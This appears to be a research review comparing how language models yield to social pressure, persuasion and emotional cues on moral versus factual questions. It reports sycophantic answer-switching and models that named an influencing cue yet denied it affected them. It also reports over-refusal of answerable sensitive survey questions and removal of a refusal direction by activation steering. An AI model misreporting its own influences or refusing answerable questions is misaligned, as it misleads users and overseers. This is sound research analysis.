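Researchers have to run the same test on norms and facts to learn whether models treat them differently. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, applied the same social pressure to both. They told models which answer experts or most people supported, without giving reasons, and counted how often the models changed their answers.

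Their experiment builds on research into sycophancy, which usually means that a model aligns its answer with what the user believes, even when the belief is illogical or false (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *It's Not Always Sycophancy*). Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, link it to training on human preferences, because people tend to favour answers that agree with them. Sycophancy overlaps with over-compliance, but a model can also over-comply with a web page when the user has no opinion. Many tests of sycophancy push models only towards wrong answers, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score, but Kim and Flanigan pushed models in both directions.

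They took 1,000 factual questions, half from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and half from MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. They took another 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a collection of labelled scenarios about everyday morality, duties, justice and virtue. They turned every question into a choice between option A and option B, and put the labelled answer in each position equally often.

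A note before each question endorsed either the labelled answer or the other option, citing experts or a majority in weak, medium or strong terms. The strongest expert note claimed that "award-winning authorities and leading experts" considered the option the only correct answer. The weakest majority note said that a noticeable share of respondents agreed with it. Combined with three versions of the instructions, these notes made 36 prompts per question. Nine models answered every prompt, producing 972,000 responses.

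Kim and Flanigan calculated two rates and their ratio:

- The **harmful compliance rate (HCR)** is the share of initially right answers that a model gives up when the note endorses the wrong option.
- The **beneficial compliance rate (BCR)** is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when the note endorses the right option.
- **Compliance asymmetry** is A = BCR / HCR.

"Right" here means matching the dataset's label, and Kim and Flanigan don't claim that the ETHICS labels are moral truths. If A is well above 1, the model follows pressure more often when doing so improves its answer. If A is close to 1, Kim and Flanigan call the model direction-blind.

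With the strongest notes and plain instructions, the results were:

| Model | Right at first, facts | Right at first, morals | HCR, facts | HCR, morals | A, facts | A, morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 48.6% | 6.4% | 13.1% | 3.26 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 49.4% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 2.43 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 47.9% | 33.4% | 68.2% | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 24B | 74.3% | 49.8% | 25.1% | 45.6% | 2.25 | 1.01 |
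| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 49.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.2% | 50.1% | 29.3% | 43.4% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 50.3% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 52.1% | 42.4% | 67.9% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 53.4% | 67.9% | 11.5% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Mean | 69.1% | 50.3% | 31.8% | 37.1% | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can check social pressure against something stable when a question is factual, but follow the pressure in either direction when the question is moral.

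According to the paper's text, harmful compliance was higher on moral questions than on factual ones in all nine models, but its table shows this for only seven. The exceptions are Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.2 1B gave up 67.9% of its right factual answers but only 11.5% of its right moral ones.

The mean A also depends heavily on a few models because it is an average of ratios. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have almost the same gap between beneficial and harmful compliance on facts (14.5 and 14.9 points), but GPT-4o's ratio is 3.26 and GPT-4o mini's is 1.43 because GPT-4o changed its answers less often overall. Dividing the mean beneficial rate on facts (40.2%) by the mean harmful rate gives 1.26, compared with a mean A of 1.58. Three of the nine models have a factual A below 1, and the difference between the factual and moral ratios is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049,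 one-sided test).

### Asking for reasoning or independence

Kim and Flanigan then changed the instructions, in one version asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer and telling the model to ignore "irrelevant social noise". On moral questions, this raised mean harmful compliance from 37.1% to 50.7% and beneficial compliance from 36.8% to 51.0%. GPT-4o's harmful compliance rose from 13.1% to 34.1%, and reached 56.0% when they let it reason at length on some of the moral questions with expert notes. On factual questions, reasoning also raised harmful compliance, from 31.8% to 47.4%, and lowered the mean factual A to 1.18.

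GPT-4o mini classified 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had given up a right answer. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the right answer in 34.8% of cases before the model chose the other one. On moral questions, this happened in 16.0% of cases, and GPT-4o mini judged the reasoning itself flawed in 81.6%. In one example, a model wrote that staying up late to help a boss is commonly accepted at work and is therefore morally acceptable. This inference from a descriptive claim to an evaluative one is weak, and the model supplied the descriptive claim itself, since the note gave only the option other respondents had chosen.

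In another version, models were instructed to evaluate the question independently and to conform to outside consensus only if the evidence provided supported it. Mean harmful compliance on moral questions fell to 16.3%, but beneficial compliance fell almost as far, to 17.2%. On factual questions, the instruction raised the mean A from about 1.6 to 1.95. Kim and Flanigan infer that prompting can change how much models comply on moral questions, but not how selectively.

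### The moral answers matched the labels no better than chance

Before seeing a note, every model answered about half of the moral questions correctly, which is no better than random guessing with two options and balanced labels. This undermines the comparison between "helpful" and "misleading" pressure, because the two differ only in whether the note supports the labeled answer. Both kinds of note oppose the model's original answer. If the model's answers are unrelated to the labels, there is no reason to expect it to respond differently to the two kinds.

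Suppose a model answers 100 factual and 100 moral questions. In each set, it holds 60 answers firmly and changes 10% of them when a note opposes them. It holds the other 40 tentatively and changes 80% of those. On facts, 50 of the firm answers and 20 of the tentative ones match the label. On morals, the labels are unrelated to the model's answers, so half of each group matches. The number of answers it changes is then:

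| | Facts, initially right | Facts, initially wrong | Morals, initially right | Morals, initially wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answers | 5 of 50 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Tentative answers | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All | 21 of 70 (30%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |

This model reproduces both of Kim and Flanigan's main findings, with an A of 1.9 on facts and 1.0 on morals, and higher harmful compliance on morals. But it treats the two sets the same way, giving up 38 answers in each. In both, it yields to pressure on answers it has low confidence in and keeps the rest. For facts, the ratio can detect this selectivity only because the model is more often right when its confidence is high.

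Other experiments support the assumption that models give up tentative answers more readily than firm ones. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times to see how consistent it was, then suggested a new wrong answer. On economics questions, it switched in 5.5% of cases when its answers had all been the same and in 21.9% when they had varied. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on logic puzzles that took many clues to check. The models adopted a user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve reliably and in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't.

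Kim and Flanigan's factual results partly fit this explanation. The two smallest Llama models were right on only 53.0% and 57.8% of the factual questions, and their factual ratios were 1.05 and 0.97. So a ratio near 1 also appears on factual questions when a model's accuracy is low. The Qwen models don't fit, because they were right more than 70% of the time and still changed right answers more readily than wrong ones.

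The factual ratio isn't always above 1 either. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models on questions of fact, logic and common sense, showing them the answers of six simulated peers without reasons. The models gave up 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one, so the ratio of corrections to losses was about 0.8. Part of the difference may come from the format, because most questions had more than two options and a model could move from one wrong answer to another. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that models generally yield more readily to right answers than to wrong ones on factual questions.

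A better measure for comparing facts with morals is how often a model gives up its own answer when a note opposes it, whether or not that answer matches the label. Weighting each model's two rates by its initial accuracy gives an average of 34% on facts and 37% on morals. Without Llama 3.2 1B, the averages are 29% and 40%. These figures don't depend on the quality of the moral labels, and they provide no evidence that the models were less likely to give up moral answers than factual ones.

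### Whether the paper's own checks answer the objection

Kim and Flanigan considered whether models were simply less sure about moral questions. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, they compared only answers to which the model had assigned a probability above 90%. Among these answers, the harmful compliance rate was 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones.

This is some evidence that models give up moral answers more easily than factual ones at the same level of confidence, though Kim and Flanigan call the analysis exploratory. It doesn't resolve the doubts about the finding on direction, because it doesn't report beneficial compliance and a model can be very confident in an answer that matches the label only by chance. The confidence measure also gives an odd result on moral questions. Harmful compliance on factual questions fell steadily from 57.7% to 19.3%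 as confidence rose, but on moral questions it was lowest, at 19.6%, for the least confident answers. Perhaps the probability of an answer letter doesn't reflect how firmly a model holds a moral view, or different models supply most of the answers at different levels of confidence.

They also repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed on an answer. A was 1.77 on facts and 0.94 on morals. However, they kept these questions whether or not the shared answer matched the label, and the published counts show that it matched only 51% of the time on moral questions. The baseline for moral questions was therefore still near chance after the disputed questions were removed.

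Those counts also imply that at least seven models agreed on 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, or 67%. Independent guessing would have produced that much agreement on about 18%. So the answers weren't random, even though they had almost no relation to the labels, which raises a question about the moral data.

The combination of wide agreement and chance accuracy could have several causes. Most of the models may have preferred the same letter, which would produce both results because the labels were balanced between A and B. The models may have shared moral views that the labels don't capture. Or the conversion into two options may have broken the connection between the scenarios and their labels. Kim and Flanigan's appendix describes the format but includes no converted moral question, so it gives little basis for choosing between these explanations. Kim and Flanigan could narrow down the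 explanations by reporting how often each model chose A and how accurate it was on each of the four kinds of moral question.

The results with different instructions have the same weakness. If a model's moral views have no relation to the labels, telling it to rely on its own judgment can't make its changes match the labels. A move away from the labelled answer also isn't a reliable basis for a classifier to mark moral reasoning as flawed.

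### DuET-PD, where models usually knew the safe answer

DuET-PD, an earlier test from Tan, Chin and colleagues' *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), pushed models in both directions without this problem. Nine models answered difficult exam questions and safety questions that each had one safe answer. Before any persuasion, they were right on an average of 38.9% of the exam questions and 70.4% of the safety questions. Tan and colleagues then argued against each answer for three turns, pushing for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a wrong one if it had been right.

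After three turns, the models had given up 79.3% of their right exam answers and 52.2% of their right safety answers. They had corrected 93.2% of their wrong exam answers and 54.2% of their wrong safety answers. Safety answers were therefore harder to change in both directions, unlike the moral answers in Kim and Flanigan's experiment.

Whether models have a higher ratio of corrections to misleadings on exam questions or on safety depends on how the ratio is averaged. Kim and Flanigan averaged the nine models' individual ratios, which gives about 1.2 for exam questions and 1.3 for safety. Dividing the average correction rate by the average misleading rate reverses the order, giving 1.18 for exam questions and 1.04 for safety, and would suggest that models are again less able to tell corrections from misleading pressure on value-laden questions. The models differed so much that neither average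 is very informative. On safety, GPT-4o mini was 2.6 times as likely to accept a correction as to be misled, while five of the seven open models were easier to mislead than to correct.

GPT-4o was hard to move on safety questions in either direction. It gave up 12.5% of its right answers and corrected only 26.3% of its wrong ones, compared with 85.3% of its wrong exam answers. Safety training may have caused this apparent stubbornness. However, the models were also much better at the safety questions to begin with, and a comparison of facts and norms has to match prior confidence, among other variables. Safety questions also cover only a narrow part of morality, which developers train on heavily.

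Unlike Kim and Flanigan's notes, most of the messages in DuET-PD included some form of persuasion, such as an argument, evidence or an emotional appeal. The others only stated the answer. Compared with those, evidence raised the share of wrong answers that the two GPT-4o models corrected from 78.1% to 85.8%, and the share of right answers they gave up from 32.2% to 40.9%. Evidence brought no gain for the open models. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the arguments for both true and false answers, so the results don't show how models would respond if only the true answer had good evidence behind it. They do suggest that bare assertion caused most of the changes in answers.

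Tan and colleagues also tested whether training could make a model more selective. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B only to resist misleading messages and another to resist those and accept corrections:

| Training | Misled on safety | Corrected on safety | Misled on exams | Corrected on exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
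| Resist and accept | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

The version trained only to resist persuasion almost never changed its answers. The CultureLens models trained to correct false norms carry a similar risk, because their training included no examples of a norm that had really changed. Training the model both to resist and to accept persuasion worked much better on safety questions. But that training also raised the share of those questions it answered correctly before any persuasion from 72.0% to 89.0%, so it may have accepted the right messages because it had learned the right answers. On exam questions, where its initial accuracy hardly changed, the share of right answers it gave up fell only from 96.7% to 73.5%. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to judge messages on their merits, as it would need to when a norm has changed since its training.

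### Newer models

Kim and Flanigan tested models that were already old when their paper appeared, and models released in 2026 seem much less likely to give in on simple facts. Yang and colleagues had a user push a wrong answer or a particular stance for three turns. By the end, the eight models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, had adopted the user's position in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts, 13.1% of those about contested policies such as abortion and gun laws, and 77.0% of those about personal choices.

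The last figure isn't mainly evidence of over-compliance. In one of the questions, a user asks whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk and then says they prefer the bath. Their preference is close to the best possible evidence on that question. It is also too general to say that models yield on value questions, because models differ widely. On contested policy, Grok 4.3 adopted the user's stance in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%.

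Reasoning also had the opposite effect from the one Kim and Flanigan found. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never adopted a wrong answer on the puzzles and equations they completed. Long reasoning let them work out the answers themselves, which one or two sentences of reasoning probably wouldn't. Reasoning was less reliable on personal choices, where there was no answer to work out. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%.

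Yang and colleagues applied pressure in only one direction and included just five moral scenarios, whose results they don't report separately. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78 moral dilemmas without an answer key. Each model gave its judgment on a scale from 1 to 7, then received a reminder of that judgment and an argument for a different position.

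The models moved 30% to 50% of the way when the new position was one or two steps from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more steps away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position that far away in 157 attempts. Accounting for persuasiveness ratings changed the result only slightly, so weaker arguments for the more distant positions probably don't explain much of the difference. These models were therefore selective about moral claims, based on how far a claim was from their own view rather than whether it agreed with a label.

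Wang and Koch tried the same procedure with four models on 17 factual questions. Three showed no clear effect of distance, and Qwen 3.7 Max didn't move at all. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment, but 17 questions are too few to give that much support, and a scale with intermediate positions makes less sense for yes-or-no questions.

### From an endorsement to a retrieved page

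A note that says what experts or most people think resembles part of a retrieved page about a norm. How much weight the note deserves depends on the norm, since majority opinion nearly settles what is courteous but is much weaker evidence of whether an act of cruelty is right. Kim and Flanigan's moral questions don't separate these two kinds of norm, so some of the shifts in answers they count as harmful may be reasonable deference to a reported consensus. Their plain instructions also told the model to "analyze the given context", which would include the note.

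Even so, in their results on these questions, a single unsupported sentence changed moral answers at least as often as factual ones. This is evidence against the idea that models' moral answers are always harder to change. A retrieved page could have a larger or smaller effect, depending on its source and the reasons it gives. Neither Kim and Flanigan's notes nor the user messages in the newer tests had a publisher or date for the model to assess.

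Using the instruction to judge independently to protect a model from inaccurate guides to court etiquette could also lead it to ignore accurate ones, because the instruction reduced harmful and beneficial compliance on moral questions by about the same amount. A model might still accept the official notice from December 2022, because the instruction makes an exception for claims that the supplied evidence supports. Kim and Flanigan's notes never included evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether models would apply that exception.

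## Added text in moral dilemmas, disputed and settled

People agree almost completely on some moral questions and remain divided on others. If models' answers follow the same pattern, added text should change them mainly on the disputed questions. Added text might then easily change a model's answer to a dilemma but not its answer about cruelty.

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) describes an early test of whether one model can change another's moral decisions by arguing with it. The first model chose between two actions in scenarios from MoralChoice, a dataset built on rules such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". The second model then argued for the other action over a four-turn conversation, and the first chose again. On 100 high-ambiguity scenarios, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed almost half of their decisions, while GPT-4o and Claude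 3.5 Sonnet changed fewer.

The researchers also measured the change in action likelihood, the average absolute difference between the probability of choosing an action before and after the conversation. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the change was 0.49 on high-ambiguity scenarios and 0.06 on low-ambiguity ones. The researchers compared the two kinds of scenario for only this pair, a strong persuader and an easily persuaded listener.

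Confidence alone could explain most of the gap, as it explains much of the variation on factual questions. Suppose an argument multiplies the odds of the other action by 8. A model that gave that action a 50% chance moves to 89%, a change of 0.39. A model that gave it a 1% chance moves to 7.5%, a change of about 0.06. The gap could therefore appear even if the model doesn't treat settled questions specially. The persuader probably also had worse arguments for clearly wrong actions, which should move a model less.

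### New circumstances in disputed dilemmas

Instead of having a model argue, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the dilemmas. They took 302 high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice and added up to three kinds of circumstance, each favouring the action that breaks a moral rule. In one scenario, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The additions were:

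- **Consequences:** killing him could also prevent further crimes by the gang.
- **Emotion:** a recording captures the hostages' screams and pleas for help.
- **Relationship:** the hostages are the reader's own family.

Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to choose the rule-breaking action, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, consequences had the largest effect. Models that usually followed the rules in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others.

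That last result compares averages for whole models, so it doesn't show whether firm answers to particular dilemmas were as easy to change as tentative ones. Models with more answers close to 50:50 tended to reverse more decisions, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 reversed decisions often even though few of their original answers were that close. In a smaller set of 20 scenarios, Claude 3 Haiku was within 20 points of 50:50 on 10, which may help explain why it had been so easy to persuade.

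Much of this movement may be reasonable. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, and the prospect of preventing further crimes is a relevant new fact. The screams add less, because a reader would already assume that hostages are frightened. The researchers didn't test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, so some of the shift from the first two kinds of addition, which made the scenarios 10 to 12 words longer on average, could come from the extra text itself.

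Sauter and Schirmer also gave the 20 scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw one version of each. Like the models, people shifted towards breaking the rule. They shifted most when the added text concerned a relationship (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and consequences (8.3), whereas most models responded most to consequences. The instructions told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the effects of emotion and relationship. Most participants were young and European. The survey shows that such shifts are common among people, but it doesn't establish whether they are right.

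In scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, people hardly moved, while models often shifted a lot. This seems to count against the idea that models are steadier on settled questions, though the evidence is limited. It comes from an informal reading of a few scenarios, all drawn from the high-ambiguity set. People who almost all favour one action also have little room to move further towards it. The researchers note that the models started out more cautious than the human consensus, so at least some of their shifts brought them closer to it.

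When a scenario contained an explicit command, the difference reversed. In one such scenario, the army orders a soldier to stand down while civilians are in danger. The additions moved people strongly but barely affected the models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them treat such an order as binding, even though it is addressed to a character in the story.

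### Matched cues, and why some backfired

Because all these circumstances favoured breaking a rule, the study can't show whether models respond equally to pressure in both directions. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, used matched cues that differed only in which side they favoured. In the main task, five models, with and without reasoning, chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. One cue read, "In a recent survey, people preferred saving" one group over the other. Others included the user's preference, hearsay and a statement about what a thoughtful assistant would do.

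How often models chose a group changed by an average of 15.0 points when a cue was added, and by 1.1 points when the test was repeated without one. None of the cues gave new facts about the people in danger. The survey cue is a descriptive norm claim, but a preference reported without reasons is weak evidence about whom to save. Most of the change therefore looks like over-compliance.

Some cues backfired, moving the model away from the group they favoured. This happened in 17.7% of the statistically significant effects on the rescue task, and was more common when the cue opposed the model's existing preference:

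| Direction of the cue | Significant effects | Share that backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the group the model preferred | 183 | 13.1% |
| Away from the group the model preferred | 165 | 26.1% |
| Model had no clear preference | 127 | 13.4% |

A clear preference therefore made a model harder to move and made opposing pressure more likely to strengthen that preference. Even when a model had no clear preference, one version of the cue had a significantly larger effect than its opposite in 44.4% of cases. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, for example, chose men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male didn't change this, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time.

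Backfires made up 30.9% of the significant effects from surveys and 37.5% of those from hearsay, compared with 10.1% of those from the user's preference. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant effects were backfires, while DeepSeek V3.2 had almost none. GPT-5.2's shifts were fairly small, averaging 7 points.

Backfires seem to depend on what the choice is about. They made up 10.5% of significant effects on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, but only 0.2% on DailyDilemmas, where the cues favoured values such as courage instead of groups of people. When cues backfired on the rescue task, the models' reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination. The models may have overcorrected for apparent bias in the cue.

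In a small pilot, a claim about an office's existing practice changed which of two groups of visa applicants GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, chose to process first. With no such claim, the model favoured applicants affiliated with a Christian parish council over those affiliated with an Islamic cultural centre 89% of the time. This fell to 11% when the prompt said that the office had typically put the parish applicants first, and rose to 98% when it said that the office had typically put the Islamic centre's applicants first. Declining to continue a discriminatory practice is sensible, but the model tended to favour the other group instead, which isn't neutral either.

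Models were often wrong about their own reactions. Blandfort and colleagues asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of the backfire trials they examined, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Asking a model whether a page influenced its moral judgment is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its answers with and without the page.

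### Emotions added to settled and contested norms

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) compare settled and disputed questions more broadly. They took everyday situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added a positive or negative emotion to each. For example, they added "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to a situation about "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting from a shelter. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. The researchers separated contested from consensus norms using estimates of how many people would agree with the moral judgment.

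Saim and Jiang describe the effects of emotions on consensus norms as comparable to those on contested norms or slightly larger. The difference varied by model, so human agreement on a norm did not consistently make models less susceptible to emotions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average effects were larger on consensus norms (+1.18 points for positive emotions and −0.87 for negative ones) than on contested norms (+0.92 and −0.52). For Qwen3 8B, they were smaller on consensus norms (+0.97 and −0.64) than on contested norms (+1.21 and −1.15).

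GPT-5.1's and Gemini 3 Flash's average ratings hardly changed for either kind of norm. On contested norms, their average shifts were all between −0.24 and +0.12 points. Individual ratings varied more, with standard deviations of about 0.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.1 for Gemini, but the changes mostly cancelled out. GPT-5.1 had also shifted by only about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in the disputed dilemmas. So the choice of model may matter more than whether the norm is settled, although two models aren't enough to establish this.

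These results don't directly contradict the earlier persuasion test, which measured the action a model chose. A rating can rise from 2 to 3 while the model still considers the action wrong. Saim and Jiang came closer to testing verdicts by using groups of similar claims, some labelled reasonable and others unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is an anniversary, but unreasonable to expect it because his brother has just died. Negative emotions reversed which kind of claim received the higher average rating in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B, 4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 3% for GPT-5.1. Some reversals may have corrected an initial mistake, because the measure counts them in either direction.

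An emotion can also be relevant, because acting "out of compassion" gives a motive and remorse suggests that the narrator recognizes a wrong. Remorse raised the ratings given by several models and by all four people who rated a sample of 100 situations. The people's average rating rose slightly, from 3.82 to 4.02 with positive emotions and to 4.07 with negative ones.

The prompt also showed models all three versions together and told them to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". This encourages a model to rate them differently, so the shifts may be larger than if it had seen each version alone. This probably affects the comparison between contested and consensus norms less, because the prompt was the same for both.

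### When the norm itself has changed

None of these four studies gave a model text saying that a norm had changed since its training, so their results are only indirect evidence about norm updates. The right answer can change because the circumstances are different or because the norm is. Suppose a user says her hearing is before a district judge, then corrects this to a magistrate. The model should now advise "Sir or Madam" instead of "Judge", although no norm has changed. If a page instead reports that the courts have dropped "Madam" for district judges, the norm has changed under the same circumstances.

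New circumstances and reported norms also call for different amounts of trust. The user usually knows who will hear her case, and the circumstances of a hypothetical dilemma are true by stipulation. A page's claim about a norm is evidence that could be wrong, and accepting it affects the advice to everyone who appears before a district judge. A model may therefore be right to accept new circumstances readily, but it is over-compliant if it accepts every reported norm as readily.

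A recently changed norm is hard for a model to handle because the old norm looks settled in the training text. Writers of court guides had little reason to question "Madam" before December 2022, so a model trained on those guides could be almost certain that "Madam" was correct. That certainty is justified only for the period the guides describe.

Suppose conventions of this kind have a 2.6% chance of changing each year. Four years after the model's cutoff, there is about a 10% chance that this one has changed, even if the model knows the old rule perfectly. The unsigned guide, with its likelihood ratio of 8, should raise that probability to 47%. If a model is 99% confident about the old rule and mistakes this for 99% confidence about the current one, it starts with a 1% probability of change, which the same guide raises to only 7.5%. The model would treat a real change much as Claude 3 Haiku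 treated arguments for clearly wrong actions.

The mistake is probably less likely when a norm changes gradually. People argued about remote work for years, so a model's training text may contain both attitudes and make the model less certain of either. When an authority announces a change without much public debate, text written beforehand contains little of this disagreement.

Lowering a model's confidence in every old norm would be a poor solution, because an announcement can change a convention but not a moral rule such as the one against cruelty. Since both may appear equally settled in the training text, the weight a model gives a retrieved page should depend on what the norm in question is based on.

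## Values that training reinforced, and attempts to change them by prompt

A norm may also be hard to change because post-training taught the model to give one answer and avoid another. If so, a model should resist a retrieved page more when the page contradicts a norm that post-training reinforced than when it contradicts an ordinary fact. In DuET-PD, GPT-4o resisted changing its safety answers, which fits this hypothesis, although greater confidence in those answers could also explain it.

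### Two explanations for the same resistance

Preference training rewards only a model's answers. If annotators prefer the same kind of answer across many prompts, training makes that kind of answer more likely on all of them. To change the model's answer, a retrieved page that contradicts the norm must then outweigh both this trained response and what the model has learned about the world.

The standard mathematical description of preference training makes this precise. Developers want answers with a high reward r, but penalize the model for moving far from where it started. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, the ideal result of training is:

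π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. For an old answer O and a new answer N, the odds become:

π(N | x) / π(O | x) = (π₀(N | x) / π₀(O | x)) × exp((r(x, N) − r(x, O)) / β)

Suppose the prompt includes the unsigned guide to court etiquette, and the starting model would answer "Judge" rather than "Madam" at odds of 8 to 9, which match the evidence. If post-training rewarded "Madam" enough to make the last factor 1/10, the odds fall to 8 to 90, and the model answers "Judge" only about 8% of the time. The guide still has its full effect on the starting odds, but the trained preference makes most of that effect hard to see in the answers.

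The rival explanation is that the norms developers reinforce are also the most common ones in pre-training text. For example, far more writers condemn cruelty than defend it. If such text had left a model with odds of 1 to 90 that the courts had dropped "Madam", the guide would multiply those odds by 8, again giving 8 to 90, so the model's answers would be the same under either explanation.

A reward for saying "Madam" isn't evidence about what courts want, so a model that resists retrieved text because of that reward is stubborn. If it resists because of a well-founded prior, it may be updating correctly. For a rule against cruelty, though, developers may want the extra resistance from the reward as a safeguard.

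Two comparisons could help separate the explanations. If the trained response causes the resistance, the resistance should be weaker in the base model, which has had only pre-training. It should also be weaker when the model is asked for a kind of answer that training didn't target, such as a report of what most people think instead of its own advice.

The trained-against hypothesis also depends on how training generalizes. The reward applies to the whole prompt, including any retrieved page, so a model that learned to follow good sources might readily output "Judge" when a page supports that answer.

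Training a model on one value can also change how it acts on others it wasn't trained on. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found this by training models on one value at a time, using 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values, and testing them on 66. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05, while the best methods based on models' internal activity reached 0.45. A model might therefore resist a norm update because of training on a value that seems unrelated.

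The 66 values came from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. The researchers left 17 of them out of the training because public preference datasets contained too few suitable examples. Developers also have private data, but a value's appearance in a published document doesn't show that preference training reinforced it heavily.

### Knowledge that a model withholds

A model that declines to answer may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have learned not to express it. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases. They gave 26 models 864 survey questions covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They labelled 29 questions sensitive because safety training often targets topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality.

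When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had given to the permitted answers, such as 1 to 4, at the start of its reply. They rescaled these to add up to 1, calculated the average answer ŷ, and compared it with the average y from the survey:

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest option − lowest option)

If the survey average is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model's average is 2.5, the score is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.80.

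On the sensitive questions, models scored 0.718 when they refused and 0.690 when they answered. Of the 23 models with alignment training, 19 scored higher when they refused. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", meaning the model has an accurate answer available but training blocks it.

They then sorted the 29 questions by refusal rate and accuracy. On 11, models refused often but were fairly accurate when they did answer, which suggests suppression. On nine, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but inaccurately, which suggests a wrong idea of what people in these countries think. Models did well on the other nine.

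The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is weak evidence by itself, because the questions that models refused may differ in difficulty from the ones they answered. A model can also score well without any information about a country. Suppose a country is evenly split between answers 1 and 4, so the survey average is 2.5. A model that gives all four options equal probability also averages 2.5 and scores 1, while no single answer can score above 0.83. If models refuse when they are uncertain, this could produce part of the gap.

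Zahraei and colleagues argue that a measurement error of this kind would also affect less sensitive questions, where they found no significant gap. This is some evidence against such an error, but models may be especially unsure about sensitive topics. When they extended the sensitive group to 222 questions, using ratings from other language models, the gap in average scores didn't replicate.

Their interventions are more convincing. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that controlled refusal. Strengthening it raised the refusal rate to 100%. Removing it lowered the rate to 0%, and the model then gave the answer its probabilities had favoured. In a second test, they copied internal activity from a prompt about one country, which the model would answer, into a prompt about another, which it wouldn't. This flipped the decision in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying the other way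 flipped it in 7 of 48. That test covered only eight of the sensitive questions, in one model.

The results by training stage also fit the trained-against hypothesis, since later training made OLMo 3 32B refuse more sensitive questions without making its answers less accurate. The model refused 9.3% of these questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference optimization and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed level.

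Asking a model how an average person from a given country would respond, instead of telling it to imagine being that person, reduced refusals and improved accuracy on sensitive questions. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 benefited most, and base models gained almost nothing.

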